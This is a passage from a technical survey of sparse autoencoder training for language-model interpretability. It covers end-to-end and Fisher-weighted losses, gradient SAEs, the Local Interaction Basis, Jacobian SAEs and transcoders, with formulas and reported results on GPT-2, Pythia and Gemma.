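One side effect is that the reconstructions shrink. The L1 penalty is lower when the code's values are smaller, and the later layers rescale the stream before using it, so a short reconstruction may still give nearly the right output. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, excluding the first token position, the reconstructions of a local SAE (one trained only to reconstruct the activation at its own layer) averaged 92% of the original length, while those of an end-to-end SAE averaged 31%. The shrinkage does some harm, because what the later layers add to the stream then counts for more relative to what was already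 there.

### Adding the later layers to the loss

An SAE trained on the output alone could learn a feature that exploits a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. To make such alternative pathways less likely, Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs with a second loss, which adds the squared error at each later layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L - \ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2 .$$

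Here $\ell$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ in the original and substituted runs. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the new terms.

The sum deliberately leaves out the SAE's own layer so that the SAE can drop information the later layers don't use. In a transformer, the residual stream limits how much it can drop because it carries errors forward, so this loss is a compromise between matching the output and preserving the representation. The balance is also somewhat arbitrary. Braun and colleagues halved the weight of the KL term, used a $\beta$ of 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 and 0.05 at layer 10, and note that they didn't explore many alternatives.

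### Results on GPT-2 Small and TinyStories

They compared the three kinds of training on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small just before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero. Each SAE started with 46,080 features and trained on 400,000 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long. They varied the sparsity penalty to get SAEs with different numbers of active features. They had chosen most of the other settings to suit local SAEs, so the comparison shouldn't favour the new method.

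The next table compares SAEs with roughly the same cross-entropy increase. A feature counts as live if it is active at least once in 500,000 tokens.

| Layer | Training loss | L0 | Live features | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end with later layers | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
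| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end with later layers | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At layer 6, the local SAE needed 2.5 times as many active features as the end-to-end SAE and nearly twice as many as the SAE with later-layer terms, which also increased the model's cross-entropy loss less. None of the three is sufficient at a strict tolerance. A loss increase of 0.144 raises GPT-2 Small's perplexity on this text from about 23.1 to 26.7.

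The advantage of end-to-end SAEs over local SAEs is smaller near the end of the network. When Braun and colleagues compared SAEs with similar numbers of active features, the end-to-end SAE's cross-entropy increase was 43% of the local SAE's at layers 2 and 6, and 65% at layer 10. One likely reason is that fewer layers remain to discard part of the activation.

The evidence on live features is less clear. The table compares SAEs at a similar cross-entropy increase and shows fewer live features in the end-to-end ones. At a similar L0, the plain end-to-end SAE had more live features than the local one at layers 2 and 6 (25,000 against 21,000 at layer 6), though the SAE with later-layer terms still had the fewest, at 15,000. Higher learning rates also left fewer live features in all three kinds of SAE at the same cross-entropy increase, so part of the difference may come from how training proceeds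 rather than from the loss.

Local SAEs barely improved when Braun and colleagues doubled the training text or enlarged the dictionary to 76,800 features, so neither change seems to close the gap. End-to-end SAEs also needed fewer active and live features on TinyStories-1M, an eight-layer, million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Both models are very small, and all these SAEs were on the residual stream.

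### What local SAEs spend features on

If the capacity argument is right, a local SAE should contain features for parts of the activation that the model hardly uses. Braun and colleagues found a clear case at layer 10, where the direction in which activations vary most mainly separates the first token of a text, which has an enormous activation, from all the others. The local SAE had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from this direction, while the SAE with later-layer terms had only two features in the same region.

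The SAE with later-layer terms reconstructed this component almost perfectly at the first token (correlation with the original of 0.996) but poorly at other tokens (0.26). To find out whether the loss mattered, the researchers replaced the component at every token except the first with its value from an unrelated text. The KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 directions they tested. At those tokens, the local SAE was therefore preserving something that the later layers barely use. But the 593 features are less than 2% of the local SAE's live features, and the two SAEs differ by about 8,000 live features.

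Feature splitting may account for more of the difference. At layer 6, the local SAE had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "Posted by", while the SAE with later-layer terms had features that responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. The local SAE's decoder directions were also closer to their nearest neighbours, which is typical of split features. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.04 higher than in the SAE with later-layer terms and 0.17 higher than in the SAE trained to match only the output.

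Not every example fits this account, since training on later layers can evidently also increase the number of features. In one region of the same layer, the SAE with later-layer terms had 48 features, mostly for the marker that separates documents, while the local SAE had two.

### Training time

End-to-end training took roughly 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training in these experiments, all on a single A100 GPU.

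| Layer | Local (hours) | End-to-end (hours) | End-to-end with later layers (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 10.2 | 10.3 |

The difference is greatest at layer 2, where most of the network comes after the SAE and has to run forwards and backwards at every step. The later-layer terms add only a few minutes because the substituted run has already computed the activations they compare.

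These figures probably understate the extra time that end-to-end training takes for someone training many SAEs. The local training times rise with depth, which suggests that the model was also running during local training. Local SAEs can share one set of stored activations, but each end-to-end SAE produces different reconstructions and needs its own runs of the model with those reconstructions substituted in. Braun and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce training time, including using less text, using a smaller dictionary, and starting from a local SAE.

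### The Goodhart objection

Bricken and colleagues saw downstream effects as an independent check on an SAE because they weren't used in training. End-to-end training removes that independence, so a low cross-entropy increase mainly confirms that the training worked. Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

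They reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance. If so, training directly on a measure of performance is reasonable, because the measure is close to what researchers want.

This is a good answer when the aim is functional sufficiency. KL divergence on new text measures how closely the frozen layers reproduce the original probabilities, regardless of how the SAE was trained. The answer is weaker if researchers want the features to reveal how the model reaches its predictions. In the earlier calculation with two directions, an output loss would favour the feature $0.1a_1 + 3a_2$, which gives the exact result but mixes two independent quantities.

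Even as a measure of sufficiency, an average over web text can hide failures on particular tasks. The codebook model that made so many forbidden moves had only a slightly higher loss than the original. Deshpande cautions that a good average KL divergence doesn't prove that an SAE preserves the model's behaviour everywhere, since his SAEs lowered the average but made the model worse at choosing between names. Neither example uses an end-to-end SAE in a frozen model, so they show only that the risk exists.

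Braun and colleagues include a more direct test in the final version of their paper. They measured how well each SAE preserved GPT-2 Small's preference for the right verb form in four kinds of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They used the faithfulness ratio of Marks and colleagues, where 100% is the original model's preference and 0% is the preference that remains after ablating the whole residual stream. Scores can exceed 100%, but these also represent departures from the original behaviour.

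At layer 6, on sentences like the one about the secretaries, the local SAE scored 96% and the SAE with later-layer terms scored 79%. At layer 10, the local SAE scored 79% and the SAE with later-layer terms scored 107%. Braun and colleagues found no clear pattern in the results and called the test inconclusive.

Training on the output alone does slightly better when their published scores are averaged. The average distance from 100% across the three layers and four kinds of sentence was as follows.

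| SAEs compared at | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end with later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cross-entropy increase | 6.7 points | 4.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Similar L0 | 8.5 points | 3.6 points | 7.0 points |

The plain end-to-end SAE at layer 6 also needed fewer features than the other two to preserve most of the preference. But all four kinds of sentence test the same grammatical rule, and each score comes from a single SAE, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

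SAEs trained on the output alone had much larger errors at later layers and learned different features from different random seeds. Adding the later-layer terms to the loss largely removed both problems, and the resulting features scored at least as high as local ones on automated measures of interpretability.

### Use in SAE releases

Google DeepMind has used an output loss in one large public release, as a final adjustment to some of its SAEs. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. As McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, they first trained the SAEs on squared error with a penalty on the number of active features. They then fine-tuned "a select few" with the loss

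$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}} .$$

The factor $\alpha$ rescales the KL divergence to the size of the squared error, and training treats it as a constant when computing gradients. A 1% reduction in KL divergence therefore counts $\beta$ times as much as a 1% reduction in squared error. Researchers can then use the same $\beta$ for SAEs of different sizes and at different layers, even though their raw errors may vary greatly.

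Unlike Braun and colleagues' losses, this one keeps squared error at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE is still penalized for dropping directions that the output doesn't depend on. McDougall and colleagues report no separate results for the fine-tuned SAEs, so the release shows that the method is practical on newer models but not how much it helps.

*ScopeSAE* describes a more restricted version for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. After ordinary training, it adds the KL divergence, weighted by 0.1, to the squared error and updates only the decoder. The encoder stays fixed, so the same features are active on each token with the same values as before, and only the directions they contribute to the reconstruction can change.

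## The view that errors should be weighted by their effect on later layers

End-to-end training is slow because the later layers must run again at every update to the SAE. A faster option is to differentiate the unmodified model at each original activation. The derivatives estimate how much an error in any direction would change the output, so a researcher can use them to train an SAE without putting its reconstructions back into the model.

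Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) included an early proposal of this kind. It starts from the idea that a feature both represents something about the input and acts on the output, and that both should be sparse. The proposed loss adds two terms to the usual ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert f \odot \nabla_f \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} \rVert_1 + \beta\, \big|(x - \hat{x}) \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}\big| .$$

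Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the model's cross-entropy, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The third term encourages the SAE to explain the prediction with few features. The fourth penalizes an error in proportion to how much it would change the cross-entropy, as estimated from the gradient. In a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, the features looked about as good as those of an ordinary SAE, but the team didn't treat this as conclusive.

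### From an activation error to KL divergence

The gradient of cross-entropy is not quite the right guide for keeping the model's probabilities the same, because the KL divergence depends on a different quantity when the error is small.

Let the reconstruction be $x + e$, where $e$ is the error, and let $\delta_i$ be the resulting change in the logit of token $i$. Substituting the softmax formula into the definition of KL divergence gives

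$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln \sum_i p_i e^{\delta_i} - \sum_i p_i \delta_i ,$$

where $p$ contains the original probabilities. (The $e$ in $e^{\delta_i}$ is the usual constant, not the error.) For small changes, the first term is approximately the average of the $\delta_i$ plus half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability. The second term subtracts the average, which leaves half the variance.

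To relate this to the activation, let $J$ be the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each number in the activation. For a small error, the logit changes are $\delta \approx Je$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top G\, e, \qquad G = J^\top H J, \qquad H = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top .$$

The matrix $H$ is the *Fisher information matrix* of the probabilities with respect to the logits. Multiplying it by the Jacobian on both sides pulls it back to the SAE's layer. MSE corresponds to replacing $G$ with the identity matrix, which weights errors in every direction equally.

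In the earlier example with tokens A and B, the logit gap is five times the second number of the activation. When the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, an error of $e_2$ in that number causes a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.88 \times 0.12 \times (5e_2)^2$, or $1.3e_2^2$. An error in the first number causes no KL divergence.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, rewrites the variance as a sum over pairs of tokens:

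$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i<j} p_i p_j (\delta_i - \delta_j)^2 .$$

A pair of tokens gets a large weight only if both tokens are likely. After "She poured the milk into the", a small change in the gap between the logits of "cup" and "glass" may matter more than a large change in the logits of thousands of implausible words. Even the distance between two sets of logits can therefore be misleading.

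Xu tested this at the final hidden state of ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, altering the state along the 5% of directions that the final matrix amplifies least and comparing the results with random changes of the same length. The logits moved less than they did under the random changes, but the average KL divergence was several times as high. Depending on the model, the KL divergence exceeded that of the random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents. The altered directions carry much of the difference between the leading candidate tokens. Xu did not test earlier layers, where most SAEs operate.

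### The first-order term in cross-entropy

KL divergence has no first-order term because it is zero when there is no error and can never be negative. It is at a minimum there, so its slope is zero in every direction. Cross-entropy has no such minimum, since an error may make the token that actually came next either more or less likely. Xu gives an exact relation between the two. If token $y$ came next,

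$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} = D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \sum_i p_i \delta_i - \delta_y .$$

Suppose an error lowers the second number in the example from 0.4 to 0.36, which reduces the logit gap from 2 to 1.8. The KL divergence is 0.0022. Cross-entropy rises by 0.026 if A came next and falls by 0.174 if B did. These changes are far larger than the KL divergence, but they average to 0.0022 when weighted by the original probabilities.

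A gradient for one observed token therefore mixes an error's effect on the model with the accident of which token came next. Squaring removes this problem on average. If one draws $y$ from the model's own probabilities, then

$$e^\top G\, e = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[(e \cdot \nabla_x \ln p_y)^2\big].$$

In the example, the derivative of $\ln p_y$ with respect to the second number is 0.60 for A and −4.40 for B. The weighted average of their squares, 2.62, is the entry for that number in $G$. Anthropic's fourth term resembles this estimate but uses the absolute value instead of the square and the observed token instead of a sampled one.

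### Where the approximation holds and where it fails

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, checked the formula in 11 models by making small changes at three depths. In all 99 cases, the measured KL divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted value, with a median ratio of 1.000. In a test closer to SAE training, Picozzi removed active features one at a time from an SAE in Pythia-410M. Across 303 removals, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the true KL divergence. The feature's activation strength alone had a correlation of 0.896, so it was already a good guide to which removals would do more damage.

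Removing one feature is a smaller change than replacing the whole activation with a reconstruction. In the example with A and B, the formula gives 0.0021 for the small error above, close to the exact 0.0022. For the original error, which removes the whole 0.4, it gives 0.21, while the exact value is 0.33.

The derivative-based formula can fail much more badly when the model is confident. If the logit gap is 10, the model gives A a probability of 0.99995, and small changes to the gap barely affect that. An error that closes the gap has a true KL divergence of 0.69, but the formula predicts 0.002. A ReLU can cause the same problem. If its input is −0.1, its derivative is zero, yet an error of 0.2 turns it on. The plateaus around real activations in GPT-2 may have a similar effect, because the derivatives at the centre of a plateau don't indicate how near its edge is.

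The simplest form of the formula also covers only one token position at a time. Later positions may use the same activation through attention, so a complete version must include the effects on their predictions. It must also include the joint effect of errors at different positions, which can reinforce or cancel one another.

### Gradient SAEs

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, used gradients to choose an SAE's active features instead of adding gradients to the loss. To test first whether the size of an error predicts its effect, they added random vectors of different lengths to GPT-2's activations and measured the change in cross-entropy. Length correlated only weakly with effect, and the effect of a vector of a given length could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. The first-order estimate $|e \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}|$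 was generally a better predictor, especially in later layers and for smaller changes.

This result partly follows from the choice of measure. Cross-entropy has a first-order term, so the gradient must predict its change well when the perturbation is small enough. KL divergence lacks that term, and Picozzi's test with KL divergence found that size was much more informative, although that test removed features instead of adding random vectors. The random vectors also pointed in every direction equally, which was the weakness of Gurnee's baseline.

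In a second test, Olmo and colleagues compared the gradient of cross-entropy along random directions and along the difference between two real activations. From layer 3 onward, the gradient was steeper along the real differences, even when the random directions matched the covariance of the activations. They took this as evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to the directions of its own features.

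Their *gradient SAE* modifies the TopK rule. Instead of ranking features by their scores $s_i$ alone, it ranks them by

$$s_i + \beta\, s_i\, \big| d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} \big| ,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. Without $\beta$, the second term is a first-order estimate of how much turning the feature off would change the cross-entropy. Suppose there are three features with perpendicular directions, $\beta$ is 10, and the encoder may keep two.

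| Feature | Score | Gradient along its direction (absolute value) | Estimated effect of removal | Ranking value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 4.0 |

Ordinary TopK keeps features 1 and 2, while the gradient SAE keeps 2 and 3. The ranking values only determine which features are active, so the gradient SAE's code is $(0,\ 2,\ 1)$, not $(0,\ 6,\ 4)$. If all three features together reconstruct the activation exactly, the gradient SAE's squared error is 9, compared with 1 for ordinary TopK, but its estimated change in cross-entropy is 0.03, compared with 0.30.

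The training loss is still reconstruction error. Only active features receive updates, so the SAE learns to reconstruct activations from features with a large estimated effect. The loss can work against selecting features by their effect. In the example, it pushes the decoder directions of features 2 and 3 towards the large component that the encoder left out, whether or not later layers need it. Olmo and colleagues kept gradients out of the loss because they found that including them tended to make training unstable and compute-intensive.

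The experiments used a $\beta$ of 100,000. The average gradient along a decoder direction was only about 0.000025, so the second term was typically about 2.5 times the first. With a much larger $\beta$, both reconstruction and added loss got worse.

### Results on GPT-2

Olmo and colleagues ran their main comparison at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, with up to 15,360 features and about 14 million tokens of training text, compared with the roughly 400 million tokens Braun and colleagues had used for their end-to-end SAEs. At the same sparsity, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and increased the model's cross-entropy loss slightly less, particularly when more features were active. This increase also shrank faster for gradient SAEs as the dictionary grew. Gradient SAEs kept an advantage in larger versions of GPT-2, at a layer about three-quarters of the way through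 each model.

They also had fewer dead features than TopK SAEs. In the next table, which includes end-to-end SAEs, a feature is considered dead if it stays inactive for five consecutive batches.

| Active features per token | Gradient SAE | TopK | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| 5 | 88% | 92% | 87% |
| 10 | 71% | 81% | 68% |
| 32 | 34% | 43% | 29% |
| 64 | 19% | 26% | 16% |

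End-to-end training left the fewest dead features at every setting above three active features. The method therefore recovers only part of an output loss's benefit in reducing dead features.

The surviving features may not be more distinct. On average, decoder directions in gradient SAEs were closer to their nearest neighbours than those in the other two kinds of SAE, and the closest pairs lay in directions with steeper gradients. Braun and colleagues treated such closeness as a sign of feature splitting, so the gradient rule may move splitting into influential directions instead of reducing it. Olmo and colleagues leave open whether the rule makes splitting worse, and they report that the features are better for steering the model.

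A gradient SAE needs the model's later layers even after training, because the encoder can't rank the features without a gradient. The extra time was small on GPT-2. A more basic problem is that the gradient depends on the next token, so two identical activations can have different codes if different tokens follow them. This violates the definition of sufficiency, which assumes that the code is a function of the activation alone, and some of the reduction in added loss could come from information about the next token.

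### The Local Interaction Basis

A researcher can also use derivatives to choose new axes for the activations, without any sparse code. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, looked for axes that leave out anything that doesn't affect the next layer and that connect to as few axes in the next layer as possible.

They first apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They drop directions with almost no variance and *whiten* the rest, rescaling each so that its variance is one. A one-unit step in any remaining direction is then a typical variation. Without this rescaling, a direction in which the next layer is very sensitive could look important even if real activations hardly vary along it.

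They then compute the Jacobian $J(x)$ from the whitened activation to the features of the next layer, for each input $x$. The new axes are the right singular vectors of all these Jacobians stacked together, which are the eigenvectors of

$$M = \sum_x J(x)^\top J(x) .$$

A large eigenvalue means that variation along an axis strongly affects the next layer, and a zero eigenvalue means that it has no first-order effect on that layer for any of the inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues drop axes with eigenvalues near zero and scale the others by the corresponding singular values. The procedure runs backwards from the last layer, so the next layer's features are already weighted by their importance to later layers. The matrix resembles the Fisher matrix $G$, with the next layer's scaled features in place of the logits.

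In the earlier example with two directions, this method would keep only the combination $0.1a_1 + 3a_2$ that the next layer computes.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the method with PCA on small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Researchers already understood the algorithm that such models learn, which uses waves of several frequencies. Across five models, PCA kept about 14 irrelevant features in the middle layer, compared with 3 for the new basis. The new features also had fewer important connections than PCA's across the attention layer, but across the MLP this was true in only three of the five models. They were no more likely than PCA's to represent a single frequency. On this task, the method therefore succeeded mainly in removing irrelevant directions.

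The results were clearer for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. In every layer of all five models, the new basis needed fewer connections than PCA to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. It also isolated the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction at each layer, while PCA spread it over several. Setting this direction to the average value for the correct group raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports the interpretation that the direction represents this distinction.

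The method did not work well on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four features tracked a token's position in the text, but PCA found very similar features. Randomly chosen features were not particularly interpretable in either basis. Researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in either basis before cross-entropy rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a small, noisy advantage. In TinyStories-1M, the gains in sparsity were more consistent, but the features were no clearer.

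Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the problem is the number of features. A basis can't have more axes than the activation has dimensions, so it can't separate features in superposition. If this explanation is right, information about later layers can't replace the large, sparse dictionary of an SAE, though it might still help train one.

### Sparse connections between features

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, combine large dictionaries with derivatives, but for a different purpose. They train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and ask that each output feature depend on few input features. They write the MLP as a function from the first SAE's code to the second's: decode the input features, apply the frozen MLP, and encode the result. Let $J_{ij}$ be the derivative of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$. The loss is

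$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}| ,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output and $k$ is the number of active features in each code.

The last term favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. For example, two input features might affect two output features through either of these matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.71 \\ 0.71 & -0.71 \end{pmatrix}.$$

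Their squared entries have the same sum, but their absolute values add up to 2 in the first and 2.84 in the second. The penalty is therefore smaller for the first, where each output depends on one input.

Neither reconstruction term weights errors by their effect on later layers. Training therefore does little to make the input SAE preserve a small direction, even if that direction strongly affects the MLP's output. Jacobian SAEs can make the computation between features easier to follow, but they are not a method for making the features sufficient.

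With 32,000 features in each SAE, the full Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. Only the active features matter, so with 32 active in each code, just 1,024 entries are needed. Farnik and colleagues also derived a direct formula for these entries. Training a pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

On Pythia-410M, a moderate penalty made the Jacobian much sparser and left the model's cross-entropy with reconstructions only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs. Stronger penalties mainly damaged the output SAE. The penalty had a larger effect on a trained model than on one with random weights, which suggests that the sparse connections partly reflect learned structure.

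A derivative near zero shows only that a small change has little effect, so Farnik and colleagues tested larger ones. They lowered an input feature by 1, when its median value was 2.5, and the Jacobian predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs of input and output features. This result is reassuring for a single MLP but doesn't extend to a stack of layers. The method covers only one MLP at a time, and its first version doesn't support the gated MLPs in most recent language models.

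The penalty makes connections weak but not exactly zero, so a researcher still has to choose how strong a connection must be to include it in a circuit. *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes an alternative in which two features are either connected or not.

### Weighting the error directly

The most direct use of the Fisher matrix would be to put it in the reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = e^\top (G + \alpha I)\, e + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} .$$

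The constant $\alpha$ keeps some penalty on errors in every direction, including those where the derivatives happen to be zero. This would protect against the failures with ReLUs and confident predictions, but the autoencoder would use some features on directions that don't matter.

For GPT-2 Small, $G$ has 768 × 768 entries (about 590,000) for each token. But a researcher could estimate the weighted error from the gradient for a sampled token, which has only 768 entries. This gradient depends on the original activation and not on the SAE, so the researcher could compute it once, store it with the activation, and reuse it for any number of SAEs.

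As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an SAE trained on this loss, although several papers come close. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) discusses the pulled-back geometry of a model's predictions but measures SAE error by ordinary squared distance. Deshpande uses a squared error weighted for a fixed task as a comparison in synthetic experiments, and avoids describing the decoder-preserving loss as a Fisher metric. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) bases the weights in its loss on how much each feature's activation varies, not on how later layers use the feature.

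Picozzi changed how training updates an SAE's decoder and improved its recovery of features planted in Pythia-410M, raising the average similarity between learned and planted directions from 0.17 to 0.48. However, that method uses the correlations between feature activations, not the Fisher matrix. Picozzi's evidence for the Fisher matrix comes mostly from deliberate changes to activations, such as steering. In those tests, the matrix's advantage over ordinary distance was greatest in the early and middle layers and shrank towards the output. If the same holds for SAE errors, a weighted loss would help most in those layers. But as the deliberate changes grew, the measured advantage fell from 92% to 76% of the predicted one, so the benefit might be smaller when SAE errors are large.

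*ScopeSAE* shows that a method that follows the gradient of cross-entropy instead of KL divergence can lower cross-entropy and still have a high KL divergence. For each token, it multiplies the activation at each layer by the gradient of the next token's log probability, then reconstructs the activation with the highest normalized score. The loss is still reconstruction error. The reconstructions lowered cross-entropy. With 64 active features, an ordinary TopK SAE raised cross-entropy by 0.10, but its KL divergence was only 109 on the paper's scale, compared with 495 for *ScopeSAE*.

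The reconstructions enlarged the part of the activation along the gradient to a median of 1.28 times its original size and shrank the rest to 0.87 times. The model therefore became better at predicting the text but less like the original model. After the decoder fine-tuning described earlier, the divergence fell to 98, and the change in cross-entropy went from −0.20 to +0.07.

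## The view that features should predict what the next component computes

On this view, the loss should preserve the output of the next component that takes the activation as input, usually an MLP. Features of the MLP's input are sufficient if they determine what the MLP adds to the residual stream, regardless of how later layers use it. This is the most literal reading of sufficiency for a downstream layer. Training on this target also takes little compute, because it requires running only one more component.

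### Keeping the component or replacing it

Let $C$ be the component, $x$ its input and $z$ a sparse code computed from $x$. A researcher can decode the features into an approximate input, pass it to the frozen component, and score the result:

$$\hat{y} = C(g(z)), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert C(x) - C(g(z)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

This is an SAE with a different loss. A *transcoder* instead decodes the features straight into the component's output:

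$$\hat{y} = W_d z + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert C(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

With the SAE, the original weights still do the component's computation, so the features only have to supply an adequate input. For a small error $e$, the loss is roughly $e^\top J^\top J e$ plus the penalty, where $J$ is the component's Jacobian. The loss therefore weights errors by their effect on the component's output, whereas the Fisher matrix weights them by their effect on the model's predictions. With a transcoder, the component's weights are used only to compute the training targets, and the transcoder then replaces them. The attention heads, the other MLPs and the final matrix keep their original weights.

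Suppose an MLP has one neuron and adds $(0,\ 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2))$ to the stream. For the activation $(3,\ 0.4)$ it adds $(0,\ 6.8)$. If the MLP stays in place, the reconstructions $(3.4,\ 0)$ and $(1,\ 2.4)$ are both exactly sufficient, since the MLP's output depends only on $a_1 + a_2$. A transcoder can produce the same output with a feature whose encoder row is $(1, 1)$ and whose decoder column is $(0, 2)$, but this feature copies the neuron. A transcoder with one feature per neuron could copy any ReLU MLP exactly, so only the sparsity constraint rules out this trivial solution.

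When a transcoder replaces an MLP, the original $x$ stays in the residual stream, because an MLP only adds its output to the stream. Later layers can still use whatever the transcoder's features leave out. When an SAE replaces the residual stream itself, later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, so its scores aren't comparable with a transcoder's, even at the same L0.

Few researchers seem to have worked on the SAE version. The Jacobian SAEs of Farnik and colleagues come closest because they keep the frozen MLP, but their loss doesn't train the input features to preserve the MLP's output. Most researchers who take this view use transcoders, which make the connections between features easier to trace.

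### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) gave the first detailed study of the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, using the transcoder loss above with a ReLU encoder. They wanted to address a problem with tracing circuits through SAEs. An SAE feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes with the input.

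Between transcoders at two different layers, the direct connection is simpler. If feature $i$ has value $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and a later feature $j$ has encoder row $w_j$, then $i$ contributes

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot w_j)$$

to the score of $j$. The dot product depends only on the weights. If it is 0.5, feature $i$ contributes 1 when its value is 2 and 2 when its value is 4, whatever the text. Dunefsky and colleagues used such products to work out that one feature in GPT-2 Small responds to semicolons in citations, before they looked at any text that activates it.

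However, the product describes the transcoder, and it describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP. Shi and colleagues point out that no bound relates the approximation error to the error in these connection strengths. They also note that the formula assumes feature $j$ is already active, so it doesn't show that feature $i$ activates feature $j$.

Dunefsky and colleagues measured how well transcoders approximate MLPs by replacing an MLP with a transcoder in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and recording the increase in cross-entropy on 3.2 million tokens. They compared this with the increase from SAEs trained on the MLP's output. At the same L0, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better on all three models, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. The transcoders had the harder task, because they had to compute the MLP's output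 themselves, while the SAEs only had to compress an output the MLP had already computed.

But Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for SAEs too, which may have hurt the SAEs' performance. Shi and colleagues report that Google DeepMind found the opposite in its first Gemma Scope release, in 2024, where transcoders were strictly worse than SAEs on MLP outputs across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. The release lists tuning differences among the possible reasons for the disagreement.

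A test on a single task also gave a mixed result. After "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small should assign higher probability to two-digit endings above 37, and its MLP at layer 10 is important for this. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the most variable transcoder features or the most variable neurons in that MLP and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features preserved this behavior better than the same number of neurons. Performance fell sharply when they included the 24th feature, which raises all the endings' scores about equally. Even the full transcoder did not restore the original model's performance.

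### Skip transcoders

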